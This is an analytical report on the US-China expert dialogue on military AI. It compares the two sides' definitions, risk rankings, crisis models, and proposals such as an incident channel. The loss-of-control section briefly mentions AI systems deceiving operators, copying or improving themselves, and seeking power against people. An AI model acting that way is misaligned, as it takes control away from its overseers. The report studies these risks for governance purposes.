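The Chinese experts note that this is "not an official military term" and that scholars developed it. They understand it to mean that a person confirms what the weapon is doing at critical points, such as when it verifies a target, when it locks on and before it strikes.

The Chinese experts' remark about the term's status also applies to the American side. The Pentagon's directive instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the American experts define in a separate entry. Both teams were therefore defining a term from scholars that their own armed forces had not adopted, but only the Chinese experts pointed this out.

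An American could argue that the crew launching the radar munition has meaningful human control because they make an informed decision at launch, provided they are well trained, the munition is well tested and they know enough about the area to judge that attacking radars there is lawful. Under the Chinese definition they don't have it, because nobody confirms the target before the strike. The Chinese definition is therefore stricter about when a person must decide, although China's class of unacceptable weapons is much narrower than the American category of autonomous weapons.

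The American definition sets a higher standard for the quality of the decision. An operator who gets two seconds to press "confirm" on a blurred image might satisfy the Chinese wording, but would hardly be making an informed decision. Many existing weapons would fail a strict rule that combined the two definitions and required a person to decide before each strike, with enough time and information to decide well.

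Two entries in the Chinese text also seem to be in tension. In the entry on the chain of decision, the AI system identifies a target and then checks that the target is lawful under the laws of war. In the entry on meaningful human control, a person confirms the target. The entries are compatible if the machine checks first and a person approves afterward, but the authors do not specify this order.

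The English version of the Chinese glossary has the heading "meaningful human control", but the heading in the Chinese version means "purposeful human control". A person can use a weapon purposefully without understanding it well, so the Chinese heading may lead a reader to expect something weaker than the definition under it.

Dong used meaningful human control as an example at the webinar. She said the terminology group was seeking a consensus definition and also trying to map how technological traditions, security cultures and perceptions of risk shaped each side's understanding of the term. That discussion was probably more useful than the printed entries, which show that the definitions differ but do not explain why.

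### Autonomy and intelligence

According to Xiao and Zhu, the two sides still differed over how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. The glossaries show why this was hard.

The American experts define autonomy as a system's ability to accomplish goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable environments. Automation is similar but covers narrower tasks. In their example, an aircraft that finds its own way through a battlefield is autonomous, while the subsystems that keep it stable or steer it around obstacles are automated.

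For intelligence in unmanned systems, they borrow the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's concept of "contextual autonomous capability", which rates a system on the difficulty of its missions and environment and on its independence from people. Intelligence in this sense is more or less a measure of autonomy.

The Chinese experts separate the two ideas more clearly, at least in principle. They describe intelligence as an extension of human abilities and part of an environment in which people and machines interact. Autonomy, in their account, is meant to make weapons less dependent on people and other outside resources. But they weaken the distinction by defining an intelligent weapon as one with technologies such as AI, sensors and automation that give it "a certain level of autonomous decision-making". They add that people should keep the ability to intervene when such weapons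 become more autonomous.

A missile could use a neural network to recognize ships but attack only the ship that an officer has selected. The Chinese experts would probably call it intelligent, but it would not be autonomous under the Pentagon's test, because the officer chose the target. The radar munition is autonomous under that test, even though it only compares signals with a list and needs no machine learning. A treaty limiting "intelligent weapons" might therefore cover the missile more clearly than the munition, even though only the munition selects its own targets.

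Xiao and Zhu took the unresolved difference as a sign of how difficult arms control measures would be to implement. They suggested a framework for classifying weapons by their levels of autonomy and of intelligence, based on open-source information. Two separate scales would at least stop people from arguing about which word to use. But outsiders may not be able to tell how autonomous a weapon is, because a software update can change its autonomy without changing anything a satellite or a journalist could see.

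### Smaller differences

Other entries look harmless until someone compares them closely.

| Term | US experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | The ability of machines to do tasks that normally need human intelligence | Theories, methods, technologies and systems that simulate and extend human intelligence |
| Intelligent cluster or swarm | Robots or uncrewed vehicles that coordinate their actions | A set of AI computing units under unified control; also, simple individuals that cooperate on a complex task |
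| Unmanned system | A powered machine with no operator aboard, excluding missiles, rockets and artillery | A powered machine with no operator aboard, with no stated exclusions |
| Transparency | How much information about an AI system is available to people | People can clearly understand how a system works, but without harm to national interests |
| Controllability | The ability to understand, regulate and manage an AI system's decisions and output | People can direct, supervise, suspend or end a system's behavior and remain responsible for it |

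The entry on clusters and swarms is the best example of the two sides using one heading for different things. The American definition covers groups of robots. The Chinese experts first quote a national computing standard, in which an AI cluster can be a group of servers, and then turn to swarm intelligence. If an official proposed limits on "intelligent clusters", meaning drones, a counterpart might object because they thought the limits applied to data centers.

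The American definition of an unmanned system excludes missiles. This also matters, because a limit on unmanned systems could cover cruise missiles under the Chinese definition but not under the American one. The two definitions are otherwise close, down to some of the wording. The American text is not entirely consistent, since a footnote acknowledges that the Pentagon also defines guided missiles as unmanned vehicles.

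Most of the difference between the American and Chinese entries on controllability disappears when the American entry on "governability" is included. The American experts use that term, which comes from the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, for the ability to switch off a misbehaving system. The Chinese experts include that ability in controllability, along with accountability.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

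The American experts define two of their risk terms with numbers. A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would do either of the following:

- permanently harm at least 20 percent of a nation's population
- make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable, though not necessarily for good

An existential risk has the same thresholds, applied to the whole world.

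Twenty percent of the population is 68 million people in the United States, which has about 340 million, and about 280 million in China. An event that permanently harmed 70 million people would be catastrophic if they were all Americans but not if they were all Chinese, unless it also destroyed enough infrastructure or land. The Soviet Union lost around 27 million people in the Second World War, roughly a seventh of its population. Those deaths alone would not reach the threshold, though adding the permanently injured might.

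The infrastructure threshold is much easier to reach because the damage need not last. Taken literally, the definition would count a failure that shut down half a country's infrastructure for an afternoon as catastrophic. Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their electricity for several hours in April 2025, which arguably qualifies. The authors surely did not mean to equate a blackout with the maiming of 68 million people. A minimum duration would have excluded such short outages.

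The American definition of existential risk sets the threshold at permanent harm to 20 percent of the world's population, or about 1.7 billion of roughly 8.3 billion people. That would be by far the worst disaster in history, but 6.6 billion people would escape permanent harm, and "harm" need not mean death. Most scholars of existential risk reserve the term for extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The American definition applies the same term to a war that permanently injured 1.7 billion people and an event that killed everyone, leaving no separate term for extinction.

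The thresholds seem to come from Cold War nuclear planning. The American experts cite *How Much Is Enough?*, an account of US defense planning from 1961 to 1969 by two former Pentagon analysts, Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith. The Pentagon then judged that it could deter a Soviet attack if it could destroy about a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry in retaliation. It was estimating how much damage would frighten a rational government, not whether a society, let alone humanity, could survive.

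Numbers still have an advantage over adjectives because they make it clear what people disagree about. But the glossary specifies only how bad an event must be, not how likely, so an expert who calls a risk existential may think its probability is one in ten or one in a million.

CISS's announcement of the Chinese risk terms gives the number of definitions but not their wording. The Chinese entry on loss of control has no numerical threshold and refers to risks that could "threaten the survival and development of humanity". This wording is closer to the usual meaning of existential risk than the American figure of 20 percent.

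### Loss of control

The American experts define loss of control as a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system. Possible causes include misalignment and a system's ability to deceive people, improve itself or copy itself.

Li Qiang, who wrote the Chinese entry, found no established definition of loss of control in Chinese writing on AI, so he derived one from the ordinary meaning of control. Under his definition, published by CISS, control is lost when the system fails to operate according to the objectives people intended, or when people can't effectively oversee it and intervene.

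The second situation is close to the American definition, but the first is far broader. Suppose a military logistics program orders the wrong spare parts, and a clerk notices and cancels the order. The program did not do what people intended, so by Li's definition this is a loss of control. By the American definition it is an ordinary malfunction, because the clerk was in charge throughout. If the two governments promised to notify each other of every loss of control, China could in principle have to report thousands of trivial faults while the United States reported none.

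Li also includes a type of loss of control that Americans would normally call misuse. He quotes China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, an official document from 2025, on the danger that terrorists could learn from an AI model how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In that case the model may work exactly as designed and obey its user, but people have lost control over dangerous knowledge. The English translation mistakenly says "without insufficient management" where the Chinese says "without effective control".

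The framework also describes a future AI that becomes self-aware, seeks power and competes with people for control. The American experts do not mention self-awareness. Their definition doesn't require it, since a system could deceive its operators or copy itself without being conscious.

Li would also extend the two legal tests for state control of armed groups to AI systems. A state has "overall control" if it finances, trains or equips a group and also helps organize, coordinate or plan the group's military actions. "Effective control" is stricter and requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular act.

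The country that built, tested and launched the radar munition has something like overall control of it, but may lack effective control over a particular strike because nobody ordered the attack on that radar. International lawyers use these two tests to decide whether a state is responsible for what a group did. The main difficulty with applying them to machines is that, under the stricter test of effective control, a government could avoid responsibility by letting its weapons choose their own targets. Unlike an armed group, a munition has no leaders whom a court can punish. The Chinese experts' entry on controllability points to a better rule, because it makes people ultimately responsible whatever the machine decides.

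The American experts also have a separate term for losing control of a crisis, "out of control AI-powered military crisis". It covers a technical failure that sets off a chain of events governments can't quickly stop. It also covers cases where governments can no longer tell which of their own actions will escalate a conflict, or whether the other side's escalation is deliberate. Such cases can happen even if every AI system works as intended.

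### What a glossary can and cannot do

The two texts are mainly useful for exposing false agreement, in which both sides accept a sentence because each reads it differently. If Washington and Beijing announced a ban on autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, American officials might think it covered a wide range of weapons but allowed a crew to make one informed decision at launch. Chinese officials might think it covered only weapons with all five unacceptable characteristics. Both governments could sign in good faith and later accuse each other of cheating.

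Someone who had read both glossaries would see the problem before the signing. The solution would probably be to replace the disputed words with a description of the conduct, for example by requiring that a crew be able to cancel an attack until a set number of seconds before impact. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, saw a similar danger in AI talks generally. She described scientists and policymakers from many countries nodding at a warning that AI might threaten human survival, and wrote that the "apparent consensus" hid a paradox.

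The two glossaries neither record the governments' commitments nor make them enforceable. The American experts state that none of their definitions is official or authoritative and that official policy will supersede them. The Chinese experts quote some official documents, but quoting a government in an unofficial glossary does not bind it any further.

The texts also cannot show how either military behaves. Schneider said in the webinar that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the dialogue was "still waiting" for comparable public documents from China. An American officer who wants to know what a PLA commander would do with the radar munition can learn from the glossary how 14 well-informed people use the terms. That is useful, but the commander may use them differently.

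## What the published papers agree and disagree on

The two teams have reported agreement on several general principles, although they define important words differently. The main statements are the essays that Fu and Allen published in December 2020 and two accounts of the dialogue from April 2024, one by Brookings and one by CISS. The experts agree much less on the harder questions in later papers, such as which dangers to tackle first and whether export controls rule out cooperation.

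### The shared principles

Of these accounts, only the one from Brookings includes all three of the best-known agreements:

- AI-enabled weapons must comply with the laws of war, particularly proportionality and distinction, the rule that attackers must tell military targets from civilian ones.
- People must keep appropriate oversight or control of these weapons.
- People, not AI systems, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

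The table shows how the four authors or institutions treated these and two related points.

| Point | Fu, 2020 | Allen, 2020 | Brookings, 2024 | CISS, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of war | A focus of the talks | Both teams affirmed it | Shared understanding | Not listed |
| Human oversight | Chinese experts wanted a threshold for human involvement | Both teams affirmed it | Both sides agreed | Not listed |
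| Human decision on nuclear use | Not listed | Not listed | Common understanding | Not listed |
| Restraint in military AI | Both sides agreed | Not listed | Not listed | Experts favored a "cautious approach" |
| Misuse by non-state actors | A risk Fu raised | Shared concern | Not listed | Shared concern |

The gaps in the CISS column don't mean that the Chinese team rejected the principles. CISS had reported general agreement on human supervision after round 3, and its 2024 report was mostly about shared risks and the two working groups. But the evidence that the teams agreed on nuclear decisions before Biden and Xi did comes mainly from the American side. Kahl repeated the claim at the 2025 webinar, and none of the three Chinese dialogue members on the panel disputed it.

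Agreeing on the laws of war required little concession from either team. China has joined the 1977 treaty that sets out distinction and proportionality in detail, and the United States accepts both principles as customary law, though it has not ratified the treaty. Fu doubted that a machine could apply them, which is the more difficult question. Allen's version added the practical point that both teams wanted the people who develop and operate these weapons to receive training and bear responsibility for keeping them lawful.

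The word "appropriate" also leaves the principle on human oversight open to many interpretations. Gardels, writing for the magazine of one of the dialogue's funders, described a concern with keeping human commanders "always in the loop". That is stricter than anything Allen reported, and anyone who read only Gardels's summary would think the teams had agreed on more than they had.

### Points that only one side recorded

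Fu described several Chinese ideas that Allen did not mention. One was to grade weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, so that people could specify the human role at each level. The scheme resembles the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. It would be harder to apply to a weapon whose autonomy changes during a mission, such as a boat that an operator steers until the radio link fails.

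Fu also wanted rules requiring militaries to lawfully collect enough data to train their weapons and to label it accurately. She wrote that countries should prohibit software that advises commanders if it is "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". Taken literally, this would probably ban every existing AI decision aid, since it is doubtful that any software understands responsibility. The sentence directly follows a point on which she said both sides agreed, but Allen's list of agreements contains nothing like this proposal.

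Allen's main contribution was an argument about timing. He wrote that governments had begun to debate cybersecurity seriously only after people had built a global network and exploited it, whereas most AI-enabled weapons were still immature. Once a military has paid for a weapon and written it into its plans, it will be reluctant to give it up. Fu also saw "an important window of opportunity". By June 2026, however, Qi Haotian, the Peking University scholar on the Chinese team, thought both countries had already widely integrated AI into their weapons and support systems (Qi, 2026, *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications*). If Allen was right, limits are now harder to negotiate than when the dialogue began.

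The 2024 accounts differ mostly in emphasis. Brookings wrote that the United States had a "notable lead" in AI for national security, which CISS did not repeat. Brookings also wanted the governments to discuss deepfakes, including how to label AI-generated media and whom to call when a fake video from one country starts circulating in the other. CISS was more concerned with bias in algorithms and with the technology's unpredictability, including the possibility that self-learning systems would exceed human understanding.

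### How an AI-powered crisis unfolds

*Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* is the most technical of the published papers. In it, Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes a model, and Kahl, Sun and Xiao respond to it. CISS posted Xiao's response on November 18, 2025, two days after round 13. Xiao mentions the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, so the exchange must date from the second half of that year.

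Sisson wanted to help the two governments decide which dangers to address first. She separates governance, which makes crises less likely, from preparedness, which limits the harm when one happens anyway. Her model divides an "AI-powered military crisis" between states into four phases:

1. **Initiation.** A technical failure or a government's use of an AI-enabled system starts the crisis.
2. **Action.** The system does something that other states can observe.
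3. **Effect.** The action harms people, infrastructure, military forces or the environment.
4. **Response.** The harmed state tries to limit the damage, confronts the military it blames, or retaliates.

The response can involve more AI-enabled systems, each of which may fail or provoke the other side, so one crisis can feed another.

Sisson lists three types of technical failure. The simplest is an identifiable error in the AI model, which engineers can trace. The second is an unidentifiable error, which they can't explain because the model is a black box or the AI is malicious. The third is unintentional distortion of a signal by the natural world, including space. Something similar happened without modern AI in 1983, when a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for American missiles.

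She also identifies four ways a government's use of AI can start a crisis, which come from combining two distinctions. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| | Disrupts a function | Destroys a function |
|---|---|---|
| **Intentional** | A navy floods a rival's sensors with false signals | A cyberattack permanently disables a rival's radar |
| **Accidental or unauthorized** | A jamming test blinds a neighbor's air traffic control | A unit launches an armed drone without orders |

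In the earlier fishing boat example, the crisis begins with what is probably an identifiable error, because the developers had trained the software mainly on images taken in good weather. The uncrewed boats then move to block the vessel (action) and sink it (effect). Country B responds by sending a warship and jamming the boats' radio links. But jamming is also an intentional disruption, so Country A can regard B's response as the start of a new crisis. The model helps explain how both governments could honestly believe that the other started the fight.

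The model has no separate category for crises that terrorists or criminals start. This is a significant gap, given that misuse by non-state actors was on the dialogue's agenda the same month. In his response, Sun suggested filling it by sorting risks according to whether a government, a non-state actor or a technical flaw sets them off.

### Three rankings of the same dangers

Sisson offers three ways to decide which causes of a crisis deserve attention first. Governments could multiply the probability of an event by its seriousness, which is the usual definition of risk. They could count the foreseeable scenarios in which each type of system causes a crisis. Or they could start with the systems that are technically closest to military use. They could also combine any of these with a judgment about how badly civilians would suffer.

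These methods can give very different answers. Suppose that officials are comparing three systems, with the following invented figures.

| | Uncrewed patrol boats | Cyber defense that strikes back automatically | AI for nuclear missile warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crisis each year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Civilian deaths if it happens | 50 | 2,000 | 10 million |
| Probability times seriousness | 5 deaths a year | 40 deaths a year | 1,000 deaths a year |
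| Foreseeable scenarios | 8 | 15 | 3 |
| Ready for use | Now | In 2 years | In 10 years |

Officials could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about where to start, because the order depends on how they rank the options. Missile warning comes first if they multiply probability by seriousness, cyber defense if they count scenarios, and the patrol boats if they go by maturity.

Each method also has its own weakness. The number of scenarios depends partly on how analysts divide them. An analyst who lists rain, fog and glare as separate reasons for a patrol boat to misidentify a ship triples the count without making the boat more dangerous. Sisson accepts that nobody can foresee every scenario, that predictions of maturity need regular updating, and that there is no accepted way to estimate the probability of an AI-powered crisis. She sees no basis for trusting one method more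 than the others, but does not think this excuses inaction.

### Sun's objection and his hybrid method

Sun is firmer about probability, which he calls "incalculable" because there is too little data on real failures of military AI. In the example, if the chance of a crisis from the missile warning system is 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 10,000, the system's score falls from 1,000 deaths a year to 1, and it drops from first place to last. No government has enough experience with such systems to tell which figure is more accurate.

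He considers maturity the most practical criterion but worries that an immature technology could suddenly come into use. He therefore proposes that governments give priority to mature systems and keep monitoring emerging ones. In the example, they would start with the patrol boats, prepare for automated cyber defense and watch the missile warning system.

Sun also wants the major powers to agree on red lines, meaning military uses of AI that are strictly off limits. Such a rule could cover nuclear systems before they are mature and without an estimate of the odds. Without red lines, the hybrid method would be much harder to defend, because it leaves the system that could kill the most people until last.

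To improve the data, Sun also suggests that militaries log the type and impact of errors they understand, and write regular reports on cases in which a system's decisions differ sharply from what people expected. Over time, these records might make probabilities easier to estimate. But each military would have a strong reason to keep its records secret, so the two countries could still reach different estimates.

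Sun thinks the rules on human control should vary with the task. A person "in the loop" must approve what a system does, while a person "on the loop" supervises it and can step in. He would require one or the other for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations, but would let some reconnaissance and logistics systems eventually run without constant supervision. His standard for targeting is looser than the Chinese glossary's definition of meaningful human control, under which a person confirms the target before a strike, because a person on the loop can let a strike proceed without confirming the target.

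### Kahl's problem and his eight measures

Kahl worries that the two countries could struggle to check each other's compliance even if they agreed on priorities. Research on earlier arms control suggests that cooperation is especially difficult when military uses of a technology are hard to tell from civilian ones. Kahl argues that AI has a "double-distinguishability problem". The same software, such as a tool for cyberattacks, may be on both civilian and military networks, and a military drone that uses AI may look exactly like one that doesn't.

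Inspectors could learn more by examining the software, but this might expose weaknesses or help a rival to spy. A country may therefore refuse an inspection even when it has nothing to hide. Kahl's answer is to look for "no-regrets" steps that would be worth taking without a verifiable treaty. He lists eight, some of which came up in the fishing boat example:

- a shared classification of failures, sorted by Sisson's three criteria
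- agreed definitions of the four government uses in her model
- an exchange of testing principles
- advance notice of exercises, followed by reports on safety lessons
- standard procedures for reporting malfunctions
- protection of official channels against AI-generated fakes, including a promise not to produce any
- a pledge of human authorization for weapons in routine encounters
- a pledge that neither country will turn AI against the systems through which the other commands its nuclear forces

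The classification, the definitions and the testing principles need no inspection because they are meant to help each side understand the other. Long before a crisis, the two militaries could also test procedures for verifying a message.

The problem Kahl himself raises affects the pledges more. A captain under fire can't see whether a person or a program gave the order. If an intruder gets into a nuclear command network, investigators may never learn whether the intruder used AI. A promise not to interfere with these networks by any means would be broader, but nobody would have to prove that AI was involved.

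Kahl finds encouragement in the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals despite their hostility. The comparison supports his view that rivals can cooperate, but it is weaker evidence that they can verify limits on AI, because Cold War treaties covered missiles and silos, which satellites could count.

### Is this a security dilemma?

Xiao doubts that technical measures will achieve much while the two countries distrust each other. She bases her argument on the security dilemma, the same spiral that Allen described in 2020. She follows the American political scientist John Herz, who proposed the concept in 1950 and attributed the problem to states' uncertainty about each other's intentions and the lack of any authority above states.

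Xiao sees the same pattern in AI. No binding international treaty governs the technology. American officials see China's industrial policy as a challenge to US leadership and tighten their controls, and Chinese officials see the controls as an attempt to hold China back. She draws a stronger conclusion from this than Allen did. She regards rebuilding basic trust as "the only viable path forward".

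She expects trust to grow through small steps, so she does not really treat it as an alternative to practical measures. She suggests that the two countries stop treating AI as a zero-sum struggle, cooperate on AI safety and help developing countries build their own capacity. She also thinks Sisson's ranking of risks would be a good academic subject to start with.

Xiao also suggests establishing "red lines", meaning subjects too sensitive for the two countries to cooperate on, and she wants both governments to stop adding to them. Sun uses the same term for military uses of AI that every major power should give up. Readers of the joint paper therefore need to know which of the two colleagues wrote a proposal for "red lines" to understand what it means.

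Qi disagrees with Xiao's diagnosis. He thinks the contest in military AI is worse than a security dilemma, because each country hopes to use the technology to change the balance in its own favor, not merely to protect what it has. If fear is the main cause of the build-up, each side can help by showing that its intentions are defensive, but if both are seeking an advantage, better information about intentions may confirm their fears. Qi still favors talks, but he warns that recognizing common risks won't be enough to stop the cycle of suspicion.

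Kahl's description of American policy is closer to Qi's view. In the podcast interview *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), he described competition with China as "jockeying for relative advantage". He rejected the aim of waiting for China to collapse, which he called infeasible and probably reckless. So Kahl sees limits to the rivalry, but he does not regard it as a misunderstanding.

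In her closing reply, Sisson accepts that the model leaves out technical detail and politics. She had found that most discussion of the subject was either too technical for decision-makers or too abstract to produce general principles. She intends her simplified model to get people talking about concepts and values instead of particular events, and to be useful "when the time is right".

That is a fair defense of the model as a guide to discussion, but the model doesn't settle what governments should do when the rankings conflict, as in the example above. Sisson leaves governments to decide whether they care more about the worst possible disaster or the most imminent one.

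### Whether and how general AI will arrive

The two teams have also differed over artificial general intelligence (AGI). At Brookings in January 2025, Dong agreed with Hass that there was a gap in expectations and offered a philosophical and a financial explanation. She said that Chinese thought treats intelligence as an endless process of learning from experience, whereas Western thought also allows for knowledge that transcends experience, which may make AGI seem more achievable. She also said that Chinese start-ups have to earn money quickly, while American investors can wait longer for ambitious research.

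The financial explanation is easier to believe. Western philosophy also has a strong empiricist tradition, and Xiao told the same audience that Chinese scientists were fiercely divided on whether AGI was near. A national way of thinking can't easily explain a dispute within one country. Dong also said that many Chinese experts expected breakthroughs within five years but weren't convinced that large language models were the only route.

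Lu said at the webinar that current methods would not produce AGI. In the June 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues, he still called its arrival uncertain, but he treated it as a strategic matter for governments. He described the American approach as "model-centric", with a few large companies trying to build ever more capable models. He said China was following a "general-purpose infrastructure path", in which the state coordinates computing networks, data and practical applications so that AI spreads through the economy.

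Lu thinks each path has its own risks. The American one could stall if its favored method stops working, while the Chinese one is expensive to coordinate and may take longer to produce a breakthrough. He presents both as rational responses to uncertainty, but China may have had less choice than he implies. Kahl estimated in November 2025 that about 75 percent of the world's high-end computing power for AI was in the United States or run by American companies, compared with about 15 percent for China. With so much less computing power, China has good reason to concentrate on applications whatever it thinks about AGI.

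The disagreement affects how the teams rank dangers. An expert who expects AGI within a few years will put loss of control near the top of a list based on maturity, while one who thinks the current approach will not lead to AGI will put it lower. Schneider argued at the webinar that leaders' beliefs matter more than whether a system qualifies as AGI, because leaders who think it does may be willing to let it make major strategic decisions.

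### How much each military publishes

Qi's essay usefully compares what the two countries have published on military AI. The comparison is relevant to Schneider's complaint that China has yet to match the American policies, though Qi does not mention her.

For the United States, he cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires senior officials to review certain weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. He also cites the US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. For China, he lists a government initiative on global AI governance and a position paper on military AI, in which China urges all countries to be prudent and keep weapons under human control.

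Qi calls the Chinese approach "somewhat more explicitly regulatory", but his examples suggest the opposite. The Pentagon's directive tells named officials what to do before a weapon enters service, whereas the Chinese documents he cites are mainly diplomatic statements about how states should behave. The PLA may well have detailed internal rules, but an American officer can't read them, so Schneider's complaint still seems justified.

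The difference is understandable. A military that thinks it is behind may not want to show a stronger rival how it uses its systems. Publishing rules also doesn't guarantee restraint, since a government can change them or grant exceptions. Still, published rules give outsiders a standard for judging what a military does.

Neither government has consistently supported international statements on military AI. China refused to sign a non-binding document on its responsible use at a summit in Seoul in September 2024, according to The Star's *Why US should adopt ‘Chinese approach’ in AI to avoid losing tech race* (2025). Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that both countries stayed out of a similar declaration at a later summit, though China's representative there called for weapons to remain under human control at all times. Beijing's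 refusal to sign is therefore weak evidence that it rejects human control, but it leaves other countries with fewer commitments to hold it to.

### Security measure or cause of mistrust?

The sharpest disagreement is over American controls on technology exports, especially advanced chips. Xiao writes in the joint paper that Washington imposes them "in the name of safeguarding national security", but that China sees them as efforts to contain its AI industry and preserve American dominance. Xiao argues in a separate article, *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, that slowing competitors has become almost as important to Washington as staying ahead.

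Kahl would probably accept part of that description. He and Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, have argued that export controls helped American companies gain their lead. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, they urge Washington to enforce strict controls while pursuing narrow cooperation with Beijing on AI safety. The two sides therefore broadly agree that the controls are meant to hold China back, but they disagree about whether this is legitimate and whether cooperation can continue alongside it.

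Sun told *The Star* that it was hard to imagine China cooperating closely with the United States on governance while facing restrictions on hardware. "Logically, that just doesn't make sense," he said. But at a forum in Hong Kong in late 2025, he described rules for military AI as possible common ground, according to Chen and Chen's *South China Morning Post* report, *Chinese and US experts agree that AI use in defence sector must be restricted*. He seems to think the restrictions limit how close cooperation can become but don't prevent it altogether.

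The record supports this milder view. The dialogue continued after Washington restricted chip exports in 2022, and Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons while the restrictions were in force. It is harder to tell whether looser controls would produce more cooperation. President Trump announced in December 2025 that his administration would allow exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, and the two governments agreed in May 2026 to restart official talks on AI. But relations had begun to improve with the trade truce of October 2025, before the chip decision, so the decision may have had little to do with the agreement to restart talks.

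American experts also disagree with each other. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the H200 decision "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* makes the opposing case that badly designed controls can damage other American interests and even weaken the technological lead they are meant to protect. The argument over chips is connected to the one over AGI because a temporary lead is worth far more if the leader is about to build a system that changes the balance of power than if progress is gradual.

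MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that official talks leave out export controls and cover only shared technical risks. That would stop one dispute from taking over every meeting, but it would not remove the resentment Xiao describes. Fu has also become less hopeful. In 2020 she thought the two countries were well placed to cooperate, but according to China-US Focus, she later told an interviewer that few people saw much promise in US–China cooperation on AI.

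### Chinese proposals in 2026

The June 2026 CISS report is the fullest recent statement of what members of the Chinese team want. It contains five signed essays but no common position. CISS posted it on August 18, but some of the essays are older. Sun's *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026) had appeared on May 13, and Xiao refers to Trump's May visit to Beijing as upcoming.

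Sun wants to build on the principle that people must control nuclear weapons. China and the United States could ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, and unofficial dialogues could discuss extending it to other strategic weapons. He would divide the path from deployment to decision into steps and assess the danger at each one, rather than seek a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems, which he considers unrealistic. Assessing each step would make the principle more precise, since a person who makes the final decision may still depend on an AI system for the warning, the analysis and the list of options.

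Qi raises the same difficulty when he writes that AI can enter these systems at many points, so controlling "the button" is not enough. In the CISS version of his essay, he also calls for commitments not to use nuclear weapons first. That sentence is missing from the version China-US Focus published on June 12. China has long had a no-first-use policy and the United States has long refused to adopt one, so Washington would probably find this the hardest of his proposals to accept.

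Dong says disinformation has barely entered US–China talks on AI except as an accusation. This dialogue is a partial exception, since the subject was on the agenda of round 11. She worries that people can make a convincing fake video in minutes, while experts may need days or weeks to examine it, and by then a government may already have lodged a protest. She proposes that the two governments use their existing crisis channels to consult for a few hours before reacting. She also wants labels on the origin of AI-generated images to remain readable when the images move between the two countries.

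Qi's most detailed proposal is a channel for incidents involving military AI. He would keep its job narrow. Officials would use it to "verify whether a dangerous AI-related anomaly is real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", and would leave the question of blame for later. Each message would follow a short template covering:

- when the incident happened
- which sector it affected
- how confident the sender is about who or what caused it
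- any signs that somebody has faked the signals
- what the sender has done to contain it

In the fishing boat example, A might report that five patrol boats behaved abnormally between 2:10 and 2:25 a.m., that it thinks a software fault is the likely cause, that it has found no sign of outside interference, and that it has ordered all boats of that type to stop. B would not have to believe all of this, because it could watch whether the other boats stopped, which is better evidence than an apology.

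Kyle Chan makes a similar suggestion in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*, an interview with Hass for Brookings. He describes an emergency hotline that would help the two governments share information, clarify who was responsible and perhaps coordinate their responses. Chan's version is more ambitious than Qi's, but Qi's may be easier to use in the first hour, when neither side knows enough to assign responsibility and an accusation could end the conversation. Kahl's proposal for standard procedures when a system has unintended effects would fit either version.

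The template could fail if a government does not realize that its own system is malfunctioning, or does not want to reveal a weakness that its rival could exploit. It could also fail if the other government does not answer. China's defense ministry declined a call from the US defense secretary after the balloon incident of February 2023. Beijing might find it easier to keep a narrow technical channel open at such a moment than to accept a call between ministers, but Qi does not explain who would staff the channel or whether they could reply without first getting political approval.

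## How its work reaches the two governments

The dialogue can affect policy only if someone in government hears what the experts have worked out. Its members have described four ways this might happen, and the public evidence for two of them comes from CISS.

| Channel | Who has described it | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Official observers at meetings | CISS staff, speaking for both institutes | Who came, to which rounds, and whether they spoke |
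| Summary reports to government departments | CISS staff, speaking for both institutes | Who received them, and whether both governments got the same text |
| Participants with government experience | Both hosts | What they pass on in private |
| Public advice before official talks | Both hosts | Whether officials used it |

### Observers and reports

The evidence for the first two channels is one sentence from April 2024, in which Xiao and Zhu wrote that both think tanks had invited official observers, sent summary reports to government departments and kept those departments informed of the project's progress. Xiao and Zhu did not name a department or an official.

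The American participants didn't mention observers or reports at the 2025 webinar or on the 2026 Brookings podcast. Edelman came closest on the podcast, where he said one aim was to offer governments new ideas "where appropriate". This doesn't contradict Xiao and Zhu, since Brookings tends to stress its independence and a Chinese state university has good reason to mention ministries' interest in its work.

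Unlike someone who only reads the report, an observer can hear which points people hesitate over and ask about them at dinner. But participants may stick to prepared positions when an official from their own government is listening, and a government that sends an observer will find it harder to disown what happened at the meeting.

A report can reach many more officials, though its contents depend on who writes it. Xiao and Zhu did not specify whether the institutes sent a joint summary or one each. If each institute wrote its own, the two governments may have read rather different accounts of the same meeting. Fu's and Allen's 2020 essays show how this could happen. An official who read only Fu's would have learned that both sides favored restraint in military AI, a point missing from Allen's list of agreements.

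### People who have worked in government

Most of the best-known members, including Kahl and Fu, worked in government before joining the dialogue, so they know whom to call and how to write something an official will read.

However, their contacts can go out of date. Kahl served under Biden, and many of the political appointees he worked with left office in January 2025. Fu's contacts may have changed less, since no rival party has taken over in Beijing.

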